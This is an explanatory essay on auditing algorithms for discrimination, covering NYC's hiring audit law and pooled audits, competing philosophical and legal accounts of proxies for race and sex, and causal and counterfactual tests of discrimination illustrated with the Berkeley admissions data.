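Pooled results also hid differences at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff use search software to draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022 and found no significant difference between women and men overall. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 0.79 times the men's rate, and for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. For non-binary candidates it was 0.30, based on only 285 records.

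The ratios for women are close to the 0.80 threshold and come from a search through many categories, so they are weaker evidence than the large gaps in some pymetrics positions. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a five-year average would not describe either the agency's early record or its recent one.

### New York City's hiring audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who rely on automated hiring tools to commission an independent "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. The auditor must report selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law therefore requires the comparison that the Missouri court refused to consider, but it sets no minimum ratio.

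The law is much less strict about separating decisions. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from many employers, and that its worked example seems to combine all the data. A vendor that screened applicants for both jobs in the example of groups A and B could pool the results and publish a ratio of 1.00.

An audit of the pymetrics games by the firm BABL AI, dated July 2025, uses applications from 2024, after the period that Bommasani and colleagues studied. In the pooled data, the software selected 59.0 percent of Black applicants, the highest rate of any racial group with a published ratio, and 53.9 percent of Asian applicants, for a ratio of 0.91. The models may have improved since 2022, or the mix of employers may have changed. The pooled figures are consistent with either explanation, and with large gaps at individual positions. The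 auditors also had no race data for 317,513 of about 475,000 applicants.

The auditors left groups with under 2 percent of applicants out of the ratios, as the city allows. One of these groups was American Indian or Alaska Native women, whose selection rate of 64.5 percent was the highest in the report. If the auditors had used them as the comparison group, the ratio for men of two or more races, who were also omitted, would have been 0.78. This is weak evidence of a disparity, since only 138 American Indian or Alaska Native women applied and the 14 groups form 91 possible pairs. But the example shows that a rule about small groups can affect whether a report contains any ratio below 0.80.

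In its summary for applicants, *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics concludes that the assessments "are fair". In a report attached to the same document, BABL AI is more careful and states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

According to Galdón-Clavell, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 5 percent of covered employers had posted an audit, and that 96 percent of the published audits reported passing ratios. The 96 percent figure is not good evidence that most tools pass, because employers have considerable discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their software, so those with poor results may not publish.

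The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes. Better enforcement would produce more reports, but they would still be pooled unless the city also changed its guidance.

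### Why a method for race may not suit gender

Researchers often write fairness methods for a "protected attribute" *A*, which could be race, gender or anything else. Wang argues that this approach treats different kinds of discrimination as interchangeable. In one test of whether language software repeats stereotypes, the designers took the sentence "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and substituted other groups, including Asians. Since the common stereotype of Asians is nearly the opposite, the new sentence doesn't measure prejudice against them. Treating groups as interchangeable can cause similar errors at several steps of an audit.

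| Step | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring missing labels | Addresses help, because many US neighbourhoods are segregated by race | Addresses reveal very little, because women and men live in the same neighbourhoods |
| Linking records from different years | A person's label usually stays the same, but depends on the setting | A person's label may change, and not predictably |
| Placing people outside the usual two groups | Multiracial people may fit with another group or form their own | Nonbinary people do not belong with either women or men |
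| Using the label in a government decision in the US | Courts apply their strictest test | Courts apply a less strict test |

Wang asks only that researchers justify moving a method from one attribute to another, and doesn't claim that every method has to differ. Pay gaps, for example, can be measured in much the same way for race, gender and disability. Sharing methods also has an advantage, since an employer that already audits for race may add disability if it can reuse the same software, but may never do so if it has to build new software.

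The more assumptions a method makes, the more justification an auditor needs for transferring it from race to gender. Selection rates transfer easily because the auditor only has to count who passed in each group. Matching applicants on other characteristics transfers less well. An auditor who matches loan applicants on household income will pair Black and white people from similarly well-off households. When used for gender, the same procedure treats a husband and wife as financially identical, even if one of them earns all the income.

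## Proxies for race and sex

Measuring a gap between groups doesn't settle whether software based its decisions on race or sex. Suppose a lender's model receives applicants' ZIP codes but not their race, and it rejects most applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods. The lender can say that the decisions were based on address, and a critic can reply that address was a proxy for race, meaning a feature that stood in for it. They may accept every figure in the audit and still disagree about what makes a feature a proxy.

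In the United States, the answer can decide whether the lender faces a claim of disparate treatment, which it can rarely justify, or at most one of disparate impact, which is easier to justify. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies, as far as possible, to stop enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In the European Union, the law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, so an algorithm classified that way is usually unlawful whatever its purpose (Weerts and Binns, 2024, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*).

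### What remains after a lender deletes race

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ZIP codes, North and South. In North, 800 applicants are white and 200 are Black, and in South the numbers are reversed. In the lender's past data, 86 percent of borrowers from North repaid, compared with 74 percent from South. If the lender requires an 80 percent chance of repayment and its model uses only ZIP codes, it will approve everyone from North and nobody from South, which is 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black ones. If white borrowers repay more than 80 percent of the time and Black borrowers less, a model that used only race would approve every white applicant and no Black ones. Replacing race with ZIP code therefore changes the decision for only 400 of the 2,000 applicants.

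The lender could delete ZIP codes too, but many weak clues can replace one strong one. Suppose 65 percent of Black applicants and 35 percent of white applicants shop at a certain chain. A guess at race based on that fact alone would be right 65 percent of the time. With five such facts, independent of one another within each race, guessing the race that most of them point to would be right 76 percent of the time, and with 25 it would be right 94 percent of the time. The model uses combinations of facts to predict repayment, and some of the most useful ones may carry almost the same information as race, even though the model never has to guess anyone's race.

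Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that proxy discrimination will happen whenever a forbidden trait predicts the outcome in a way that no permitted data captures more directly. For example, an insurer's model that can't use genetic tests or family history might use television habits, spending or location instead. The risk is lower when the forbidden trait predicts the outcome only through something the company could measure. If a lender records income and debts accurately, its model is less likely to rely on a substitute for race, so collecting more data can work better than deleting it.

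### Strong correlation

On the simplest account, a feature is a proxy for race or sex if it correlates strongly with it. Two cases about sex show why "strongly" is hard to define. In the first, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example loosely based on a real case, hiring software marks down graduates of women's colleges such as Wellesley and Smith because past graduates did badly in the job. The second is *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 US Supreme Court case about the lifelong preference Massachusetts gave veterans for state civil service jobs. At the time, 97.7 percent of veterans were men, because the military excluded women from most positions.

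Suppose that 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply for the software job, and that 100 of the women attended women's colleges. Everyone the software marks down for attending one is a woman, but the other 98 percent of women are unaffected. On the usual scale, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match, the correlation between sex and attending such a college is only 0.10. The correlation between race and ZIP code in the lending example is 0.60. A threshold high enough to exclude trivial correlations would therefore miss women's college attendance, even though an applicant who attended one is almost certainly a woman and ZIP code is a less certain guide to race. In *Feeney*, the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy partly because nonveterans included men as well as women.

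A strong correlation can also have an innocent explanation. A hospital that hires only licensed midwives will exclude nearly all men, but it isn't rejecting applicants for being men. Correlation alone can't distinguish the licence from a requirement the hospital invented to keep men out. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, considers both how much correlation is too much and how much a variable contributes to a lawful goal, and a midwifery licence contributes a great deal.

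### Predictive power that comes through race

Prince and Schwarcz look instead at why a feature is useful. They count a practice as proxy discrimination if it harms a protected group disproportionately and is useful "at least in part" because it does so. To test a predictive model, they suggest controlling for the protected trait by comparing people of the same race or sex. The table shows three possible explanations for the repayment rates in North and South.

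| Share who repay | Black, North | White, North | Black, South | White, South | All North | All South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code predicts only through race | 70% | 90% | 70% | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| Race predicts only through ZIP code | 86% | 86% | 74% | 74% | 86% | 74% |
| Both predict separately | 78% | 88% | 72% | 82% | 86% | 74% |

A lender that doesn't record race sees only the last two columns, which are the same in every row. In the top row, people of the same race repay at the same rate wherever they live, so the ZIP code is useful only because it indicates race. In the middle row, the ZIP code is just as useful after controlling for race, perhaps because people in South have less wealth. In the bottom row, the 12-point gap between ZIP codes falls to 6 points among people of the same race. A model without race data would attribute all 12 points to the ZIP code and overstate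 the effect of living in South, an error called omitted-variable bias.

Whether the bottom row involves a proxy depends on how strictly one reads the account. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe a version in which a proxy must predict the outcome *only* because it correlates with the protected trait. On that version, the ZIP code isn't a proxy, and real ZIP codes will rarely be proxies, because they also indicate wealth and income. The wording "at least in part" is broader and covers the bottom row if nothing the lender is allowed to measure would explain the remaining difference between Black and white borrowers.

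The women's colleges fit the account well. If their graduates did no worse than other women in the company's records, attending one of the colleges predicted failure only because it indicated sex. But the records might reflect managers who underrated women, and this comparison would not reveal that. The veterans' preference does not fit the account, because it would have rewarded military service just as well if half of all veterans had been women.

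Under this account, a feature can also be a proxy for one trait but not another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it indicates genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more are Black, because Black members would still make more claims than Black non-members.

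### Past injustice, with or without a correlation

The lender approves exactly the same people in the top and middle rows, so some people will find it odd that it has a proxy only in the top one. They may object more to how South became poor and mostly Black. Hellman proposed, and later criticised, an account on which a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the protected trait because of a history of discrimination or injustice. ZIP codes qualify because of housing discrimination, and veteran status qualifies because the military excluded women. Women's colleges arguably qualify too, since many were founded when leading colleges refused to admit women.

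The account doesn't fit the Facebook group well. People with a genetic risk might seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them, so the correlation needn't come from injustice. Yet charging members more looks like a way around a ban on using genetic data. The account also counts a district's ZIP code as a proxy if Black families live there because estate agents once kept them out of other districts, but not if recent Black immigrants settled there to be near relatives, even though a lender that avoids either district excludes as many Black applicants. A defender can answer that only the lender avoiding the first district adds to an earlier wrong.

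Gabbrielle Johnson drops the requirement of a correlation. On Johnson's view, as Hellman quotes it, a feature counts as a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the protected group. Suppose banks refused for decades to lend in a Black neighbourhood, so its houses lost value. The neighbourhood now has the same racial mix as the rest of the city, but a lender's software still marks down applicants from there because house prices are low. The ZIP code no longer predicts an applicant's race, and an audit would find a ratio of about 1.00, but it is still a proxy for race on Johnson's account.

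Johnson draws on theories of language and mind in which what a thought is about depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what is in the thinker's head. According to York University's news site, YFile, which summarised a talk by Johnson, a feature represents a protected group if and only if it "constitutively" depends on discrimination against a marginalised group. Software can therefore use a proxy without anyone intending it to. Johnson similarly argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that seemingly innocuous ways of processing information can produce bias in both people and machines.

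One objection is that white residents of the neighbourhood now suffer as much as Black ones, so it's unclear why the software's rule is racial and not just unfair to everyone who lives there. Johnson can reply that the account explains what the ZIP code represents, not who gets hurt. Hellman's objection is more damaging: Johnson treats the fact that a case "feels morally dubious" as evidence that the feature is meaningfully connected to a protected group. This reasoning may reveal which features people should object to, not what the features represent.

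### Intention and the veterans' preference

In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court ruled that the preference was not sex discrimination unless Massachusetts had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not just "in spite of" that effect. On this account, a criterion is a proxy for race or sex only if someone chose it because of its effect on that group. Redlining clearly qualifies. Banks and insurers responded to bans on racial discrimination in the mid-twentieth century by refusing to serve mostly Black districts, and Prince and Schwarcz note that many of them were deliberately avoiding Black customers. But if a lender only tells its software to predict repayment, and the software selects ZIP codes, the ZIP codes are not a proxy on this account.

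The law is less clear about whether intention is enough to make a neutral criterion an unlawful proxy. Suppose a college favours applicants whose parents have no degree because it hopes to admit more Black students. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told organisations receiving federal money that neutral criteria, including "geographic targeting", could be unlawful proxies if the organisations used them intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Other lawyers, including Hellman, think a college may pursue diversity this way.

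The accounts require different evidence, and an auditor who has only the lender's files can apply just two of them.

| What makes a feature a proxy | What an auditor would examine | ZIP code | Women's colleges | Veterans' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation | How far the feature and the group overlap, in both directions | Yes, where housing is segregated | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |
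| Predicts only through the trait | Whether it still predicts among people of the same race or sex | Usually not | Yes, if graduates did as well as other women | No |
| Injustice explains the correlation | The overlap, and the history behind it | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| A chain of causes starting with discrimination (Johnson) | The history alone | Yes, even if the overlap has gone | Yes, if bias against women explains the low ratings | Probably |
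| Intention | Emails, minutes and instructions to developers | Only if the lender chose it to exclude Black people | Only if someone chose it to exclude women | No, according to the Court |

The first two accounts need race labels, so errors in imputed labels can change the result. If a lender infers race partly from addresses, it will build a correlation between race and ZIP code into the labels. The historical accounts need archival records, which may exist for a well-known neighbourhood but rarely for a combination of 25 shopping habits.

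### Hu's argument that some correlations are part of race

All these accounts assume that the proxy and the protected trait are different things. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, rejects that assumption for many of the correlations that software finds. Applied to the lender, Hu's argument goes as follows:

1. A race is a social position that people occupy because of certain bodily traits, such as skin colour.
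2. Statistical regularities partly make up that position. Being Black in the United States consists partly in being more likely to live in certain neighbourhoods and to have little wealth.
3. A model that predicts repayment from ZIP codes acts on some of those regularities.
4. Acting on the regularities that make up a social position is acting on that position.
5. The model therefore acts on race, although its data don't include anyone's race.

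Steps 1 and 2 are Hu's thick constructivism. Step 4 is plausible in other cases. Suppose a landlord charges more to anyone who can't vote, needs a permit to work and could face deportation. The landlord never asks about citizenship, but lacking those rights is much of what it is to be a foreigner, so we can say the landlord is charging foreigners more without needing a theory of proxies to explain why.

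The usual alternative is to list the causal effects of race and decide which of them count as race. Hu thinks this fails because it avoids the question of what race is. Race may affect a person's address through a landlord's prejudice and their income through a poor school, but a list of these effects doesn't show which ones a lender may use.

Step 4 doesn't hold for every part of a thing. Being unmarried is part of being a bachelor, but a tax on unmarried people isn't a tax on bachelors as such, because unmarried women pay it too. Likewise, the lender also turned down 200 white applicants from South. The landlord's three questions differ because together they fit foreigners and hardly anyone else. Hu's argument is therefore more convincing for a model that combines dozens of features than for one that uses a single feature, because dozens of features together may closely match the social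 position of Black Americans.

The argument also fits some of the standard cases better than others. Someone who extended it to sex could say that in 1979, being shut out of most military jobs was part of women's social position, so the veterans' preference acted on sex. But few women attend women's colleges, so attending one is hardly part of women's general social position. A thick constructivist who objects to the hiring software may still have to call attendance at a women's college a proxy for sex.

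### Whether every useful predictor becomes racial

Income, wealth, home ownership and schooling all differ on average between Black and white Americans. If each difference is part of race, a lender can hardly predict repayment without acting on race. A bank that redlines a district and a bank that checks whether an applicant can afford the instalments would then both be acting on race, and the label would not help anyone distinguish the two practices.

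A supporter of Hu could answer that only the regularities that make up a racial position count. If a preference for one brand of toothpaste correlated with race by coincidence, a model that used it would not be acting on race merely because of that correlation. This answer avoids an absurd conclusion but doesn't help the lender much, because neighbourhood and wealth are among the regularities most likely to count and also among the most useful predictors.

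A better answer is to accept that many predictors are racial but deny that using them is always wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, argue that race and the features relevant to a decision often help constitute each other, so researchers have to say what just treatment would be, given the differences that define race. On this view, the bank that checks affordability and the bank that redlines both act on race. The first can defend its practice on the grounds that people who borrow more than they can repay may lose their homes, but the second has no comparable defence.

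This answer separates acting on race from acting wrongly, but discrimination law usually treats acting on race as wrong. If a court accepted Hu's conclusion and left the rest of US law unchanged, ordinary credit scoring would need the kind of justification that courts seldom accept. In the European Union, it might have no defence. Accepting Hu's argument would therefore mean either using prediction far less or changing the law to allow more justifications for acting on race.

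An auditor could measure how much a model relies on neighbourhood or wealth by removing each feature and rescoring everyone. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents algorithms that search trained models for the use of proxies and remove it. Neither method can show that a regularity is part of race. To show that, the auditor would need research on segregation and wealth, as well as a reason to accept step 2.

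### What sceptics and naturalists could accept

A population naturalist will reject Hu's first step. If races are populations with different ancestry, losing a job or moving to another ZIP code doesn't change anything that makes up a person's race, so the lender acts on something correlated with race. But a naturalist who allows more than one concept of race, as Quayshawn Spencer and Michael Hardimon do, could accept a version of Hu's conclusion that applies to race in a social sense. A thin constructionist will accept that race is social but reject the second step, because they treat poverty as an effect of race.

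A sceptic who thinks races don't exist can't agree that the lender acts on race, but could accept that the software sorts people by the social position that goes with being classified as Black. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, offer a different description, starting with cases where the discriminator gets the victim's race wrong. If a landlord rejects a white man because he thinks the man is Black, the man's actual race can't explain the rejection, but the landlord's racial attitudes can. Singh and Wodak argue that cases where the discriminator is right need the same kind of explanation, so discrimination gives no reason to believe that races exist.

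Software has no racial attitudes, so this explanation doesn't apply directly to the lender's model. A sceptic who accepts the explanation would have to look for racial attitudes among the people who shaped the data, such as the bankers who once refused to lend in South. Johnson's account leads to much the same investigation, and the sceptic can carry it out without deciding whether anyone in South is really Black.

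### Calling a feature a proxy as a normative choice

Hellman argues that people use "proxy" to describe several different relationships, and that the relationships themselves don't show which use is correct. What matters in discrimination cases is whether to treat a feature *as if* it were the protected trait. Calling a ZIP code a proxy in this normative sense means holding a lender that uses it to the standard for decisions based on race. It doesn't mean the lender has done wrong, since even a decision based on race is sometimes justified.

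Whether to treat the ZIP code as race depends on two disputes. One is whether discrimination requires a person to take race as a reason, or only requires race to cause worse treatment. If it requires a reason, software will hardly ever use proxies unless someone tells it to. The other is why the law protects race and sex. Hellman thinks the law protects them because treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. Marking down Wellesley graduates expresses much the same contempt as marking down women, so attending Wellesley is a proxy for sex. ZIP codes are less clear, because the answer depends on how widely people associate them with redlining. A preference for students whose parents have no degree doesn't demean anyone, so it isn't a proxy for race even if a college adopts it to admit more Black students.

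On this approach, courts can sometimes avoid asking what a protected trait is. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, it makes no practical difference whether using a wheelchair is part of being disabled or a proxy for it. The same could be true of ZIP codes and race. But on Hu's account, some features that Hellman would not treat as proxies, perhaps including income, may be part of race. In those cases, the disagreement about what race is would still affect the result.

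Even formal definitions rely on a choice of this kind. According to *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, Kilbertus and colleagues define a predictor as free of proxy discrimination through a feature *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z′*:

P(*Ŷ* | do(*Z* = *z*)) = P(*Ŷ* | do(*Z* = *z′*))

Here *Ŷ* is the prediction, and "do" means that someone sets the feature to a value instead of observing it. In a simple model, an auditor could test whether the software uses ZIP codes by changing every applicant's ZIP code from South to North and checking whether the scores change. But the definition applies only to features that correlate with the protected trait, result from it and "should not affect the prediction", and the formula can't determine which features those are.

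*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, finds the same kind of choice in US court decisions. Courts have called ancestry and geographic location proxies for race, but have declined to treat pending criminal charges or hairstyles closely associated with Black people as proxies. The article argues that no formal property separates the two groups, and that judges have relied on their own intuitions about race. Some supposed proxies also helped to create the racial categories. In 1920, when US law restricted naturalisation to white people and people of African origin, a court in Oregon ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, could become a citizen. On the government's appeal, the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu" born in Amritsar was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not.

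Even given this history, some choices of proxies can be better than others. A court can give reasons for treating hairstyles like race, for example that employers have used rules about hair to exclude Black workers. Software developers now make many such choices before any court sees them, and seldom have to explain them. A developer who deletes ZIP codes and keeps arrest records has chosen to treat ZIP codes like race and arrest records differently, even if only because ZIP codes looked more suspicious.

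## Race and sex as causes in models of discrimination

Courts and researchers can test for discrimination without deciding which features are proxies by asking whether the decision would have been different if the person had been of another race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court said this test directs us to "change one thing at a time and see if the ...". The same idea guides many hiring experiments and several definitions of fair software, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*.

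The test treats race or sex as a cause of the decision, but it is hard to change only that trait. If a woman had been a man, she might also have had a different education, job and income, and the auditor has to decide which of these to change as well.

### Admissions at Berkeley

In the standard example, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women who applied in 1973. Within individual departments, the gap mostly disappeared. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments.

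| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants. About half of the men applied to one of them, but only 7 percent of the women did. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that there was no lawsuit over the gap, though some accounts say there was.

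### Causal diagrams and direct effects

The percentages alone don't settle whether to compare all applicants or only those in the same department. A causal diagram is meant to help with that choice. It shows each feature as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reproduce a diagram of the Berkeley case by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this method. It has three arrows: from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. Two equations express the same assumptions:

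*D* = *f*(*S*) and *A* = *g*(*S*, *D*)

In a simple causal model of admissions, an applicant's department *D* depends on sex *S*, and admission *A* depends on both *D* and *S*. Full models also include unrecorded influences on each feature, such as an applicant's tastes.

An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value. For example, do(*D* = history) describes what would happen if everyone had to apply to history. This can differ from what happened to the people who chose history, because they may have been unusually good at it.

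Interventions can separate two effects of sex on admission. The direct effect follows the arrow from sex to admission, and the indirect effect goes through the choice of department. One way to measure the direct effect is to fix the department and change only the applicant's sex. The direct effect favours women by 20 percentage points in department A and men by 4 in department E.

Another measure, the natural direct effect, keeps people in the departments they would have chosen anyway. Suppose the 2,691 men had applied as women, but to the departments they actually chose. At the women's admission rates, 51 percent would have got in instead of 45 percent. If they had also chosen departments in the same proportions as the women did, 30 percent would have got in. The overall drop of 15 percentage points therefore combines a direct effect of 6 points in favour of women and an indirect effect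 of 21 points against them. But starting from the women's choices of department gives a direct effect of about zero, so an auditor has to report whose choices the calculation held fixed.

These figures also depend on the assumption that nothing else influences both the choice of department and admission. Suppose 60 percent of the women who apply to an engineering department are strong candidates, compared with 40 percent of the men. The department admits 60 percent of strong men and 10 percent of weak men, but only 45 percent of strong women and 7.5 percent of weak women. The department therefore admits 30 percent of each sex, even though every woman has a worse chance than an equally strong man.

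According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Pearl treats the direct effect as a measure of intentional discrimination. A critic could count the indirect effect as discrimination too, especially if women avoided a department because it had treated earlier women badly. The diagram separates the two effects, but it can't settle whether the indirect one is discrimination.

### Whether race and sex can be causes at all

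Some statisticians would reject the diagram because it treats sex as a cause. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that something is a cause only if an experimenter could change it. Holland concluded in 1986 that race isn't a cause in this sense, because a researcher can't assign people a race the way they can assign patients a drug in a trial.

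Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour argued the opposite in a 2014 commentary, "Race and Sex Are Causes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite them and Pearl for the reply that something can be a cause even if people cannot manipulate it. The reply is convincing on this point. The moon causes tides, although nobody can move it, and researchers established that smoking causes cancer without forcing anyone to smoke.

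The slogan is still right that anyone who claims an effect of race should say what change they have in mind. Changing a fetus's genes so that the child has darker skin would be one such change, but it isn't what courts mean when they ask about discrimination. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex are causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. This answers Holland, but anyone who uses the shorthand still has to list the smaller changes.

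### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned the "would it have been different?" test into a criterion for software. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally, for a person with protected attribute *A* = *a* and other recorded features *X* = *x*, the software has to satisfy:

P(*Ŷ*(*A*←*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A*←*a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

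Here *Ŷ* is the prediction, and *A*←*a′* means the model sets the attribute to another value. The equation must hold for every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a′*. The part after the bar is the same on both sides because both sides describe the same person.

The calculation has three steps. Suppose a law school's model assumes that an applicant's test score equals their knowledge, minus 5 points if they are Black, because Black applicants have had less access to coaching. A Black applicant scores 70.

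1. Work out the unrecorded features from the recorded ones. The applicant's knowledge must be 75.
2. Set race to white and leave knowledge alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on race. The score becomes 75.

If the school admits people who score at least 72, it rejects the actual applicant but would have accepted the counterfactual one, so its rule fails the test. A rule based on estimated knowledge, which is 75 for both, gives them the same decision. In general, software passes if it uses only features that aren't effects of the protected attribute.

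Because of the third step, this criterion differs from changing the entry in the race column, and deleting race can be the wrong remedy. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars without recording race will overcharge that group. Knowing the driver's race would let the insurer discount the part of the preference that race explains.

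Kusner and colleagues tried the method on records of 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex had affected every available measure, including grades and entrance test scores. One of their models therefore predicted those grades and scores from race and sex, then used only the differences between the actual and predicted values to predict first-year law grades. Its typical error was about 5 percent larger than that of a model using all the variables, including race and sex. This loss of accuracy is small, but the experiment assumed that the causal model was right and so couldn't test it.

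Counterfactual fairness and the direct effect of sex lead to different conclusions about Berkeley. Many of the women would have applied to other departments if they had been men, and more of them would have got in. The admissions process therefore fails counterfactual fairness, even if no committee favoured a man. Kusner and colleagues allow for versions of the criterion that ignore some causal paths, but someone has to decide that the path through department is acceptable before ignoring it.

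### What the criterion asks of an auditor

To apply counterfactual fairness in full, an auditor needs a causal model's equations as well as its diagram, and data can't establish the equations. Suppose half of all women and half of all men have a gap in their employment history, and software rejects everyone with a gap and no one else. In one model, illness causes the gaps, and nobody's history would change with their sex. In another, everyone with a gap would have had none as a member of the other sex, and everyone without a gap would have had one. Both models fit the data, and even an experiment that could assign people a sex couldn't distinguish them, because half of each group would have a gap under either model. But the software is counterfactually fair only under the first model, since under the second everyone would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other sex.

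Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data and recommend treating any model as provisional. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that the auditor first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, developed a version for auditing individual complaints. In their example, a bank turns down a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. Their model of how gender affects pay and savings implies that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and savings of 13,852. An ordinary test compares her with men who have finances like hers. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead compare a group of women with finances like hers to a group of men with finances like those the model predicts for her as a man. Using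 groups lets them check whether the difference could be due to chance. In their experiments, the method found more cases of possible discrimination than the ordinary test.

The new test flags some of the extra cases because it counts unequal pay against the bank, even if the bank had no part in it. Whether it should depends on what the bank is responsible for. Alvarez and Ruggieri say the causal model has no "ground truth" and represents an agreed view of the problem, so a bank that rejects the model can reject the result.

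An auditor may sometimes be able to do without a causal model. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, shows that software that satisfies counterfactual fairness also has equal selection rates, and that software with equal selection rates needs only a trivial change to be counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence, and a simple case shows that the two criteria can't be identical. A school that admits the best-prepared half of the men and the worst-prepared half of the women has equal selection rates, but almost everyone it admits would have been rejected as a member of the other sex.

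If nothing outside the model affects both a person's sex and the other features, unequal selection rates are enough to show that the software fails. An auditor who accepts that assumption needs the full equations only when the rates are equal.

### The modularity objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that these methods misrepresent sex before any calculation begins. Their argument concerns modularity, the assumption that one causal link in a model can be changed while the others stay as they are:

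1. A causal diagram can separate the effects of sex only if its links are modular.
2. Sex, as a social category, consists partly of facts that the diagram shows as its effects, such as the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics.
3. Changing one of those facts changes what sex is, so there is no reason to expect its other links to stay the same.
4. The diagram therefore can't show what happens when sex alone varies.

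The first premise is standard among users of causal diagrams. Defining the natural direct effect at Berkeley, for example, required changing how sex affected admission without changing how it affected department choice.

For the second premise, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. A diagram might show Catholicism causing people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe that the Pope is infallible. If those links were modular, every Catholic could switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what Catholicism is or its other effects. That is absurd because Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so the relation between them is constitutive rather than causal.

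They also argue that sex discrimination can be a distinctive wrong only if sex is more than a bodily trait. An official who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind. But rejecting women is wrong in a further way, because so many other people and institutions treat women differently. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, attached earlobes would also become more than a bodily trait.

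The second argument is weaker than the first. It shows that the wrong of discrimination depends on social facts, but those facts don't have to be part of the trait. Similarly, leaving a child outdoors overnight is much worse in winter, but winter isn't part of the child. A thin constructionist can say that women's history of exclusion makes sex discrimination especially serious and still draw department choice as an effect of sex in a causal diagram.

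The objection is also weaker for individuals than for whole populations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is. Likewise, one woman can apply to mathematics without making it any less of a men's subject. An auditor can ask how a department would have treated her as a man without imagining a different society. But an auditor who asks how women would fare if equal numbers of women and men applied to mathematics is imagining a society in which being a woman might mean something else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the answer reveals whether admissions discriminate in the society that exists.

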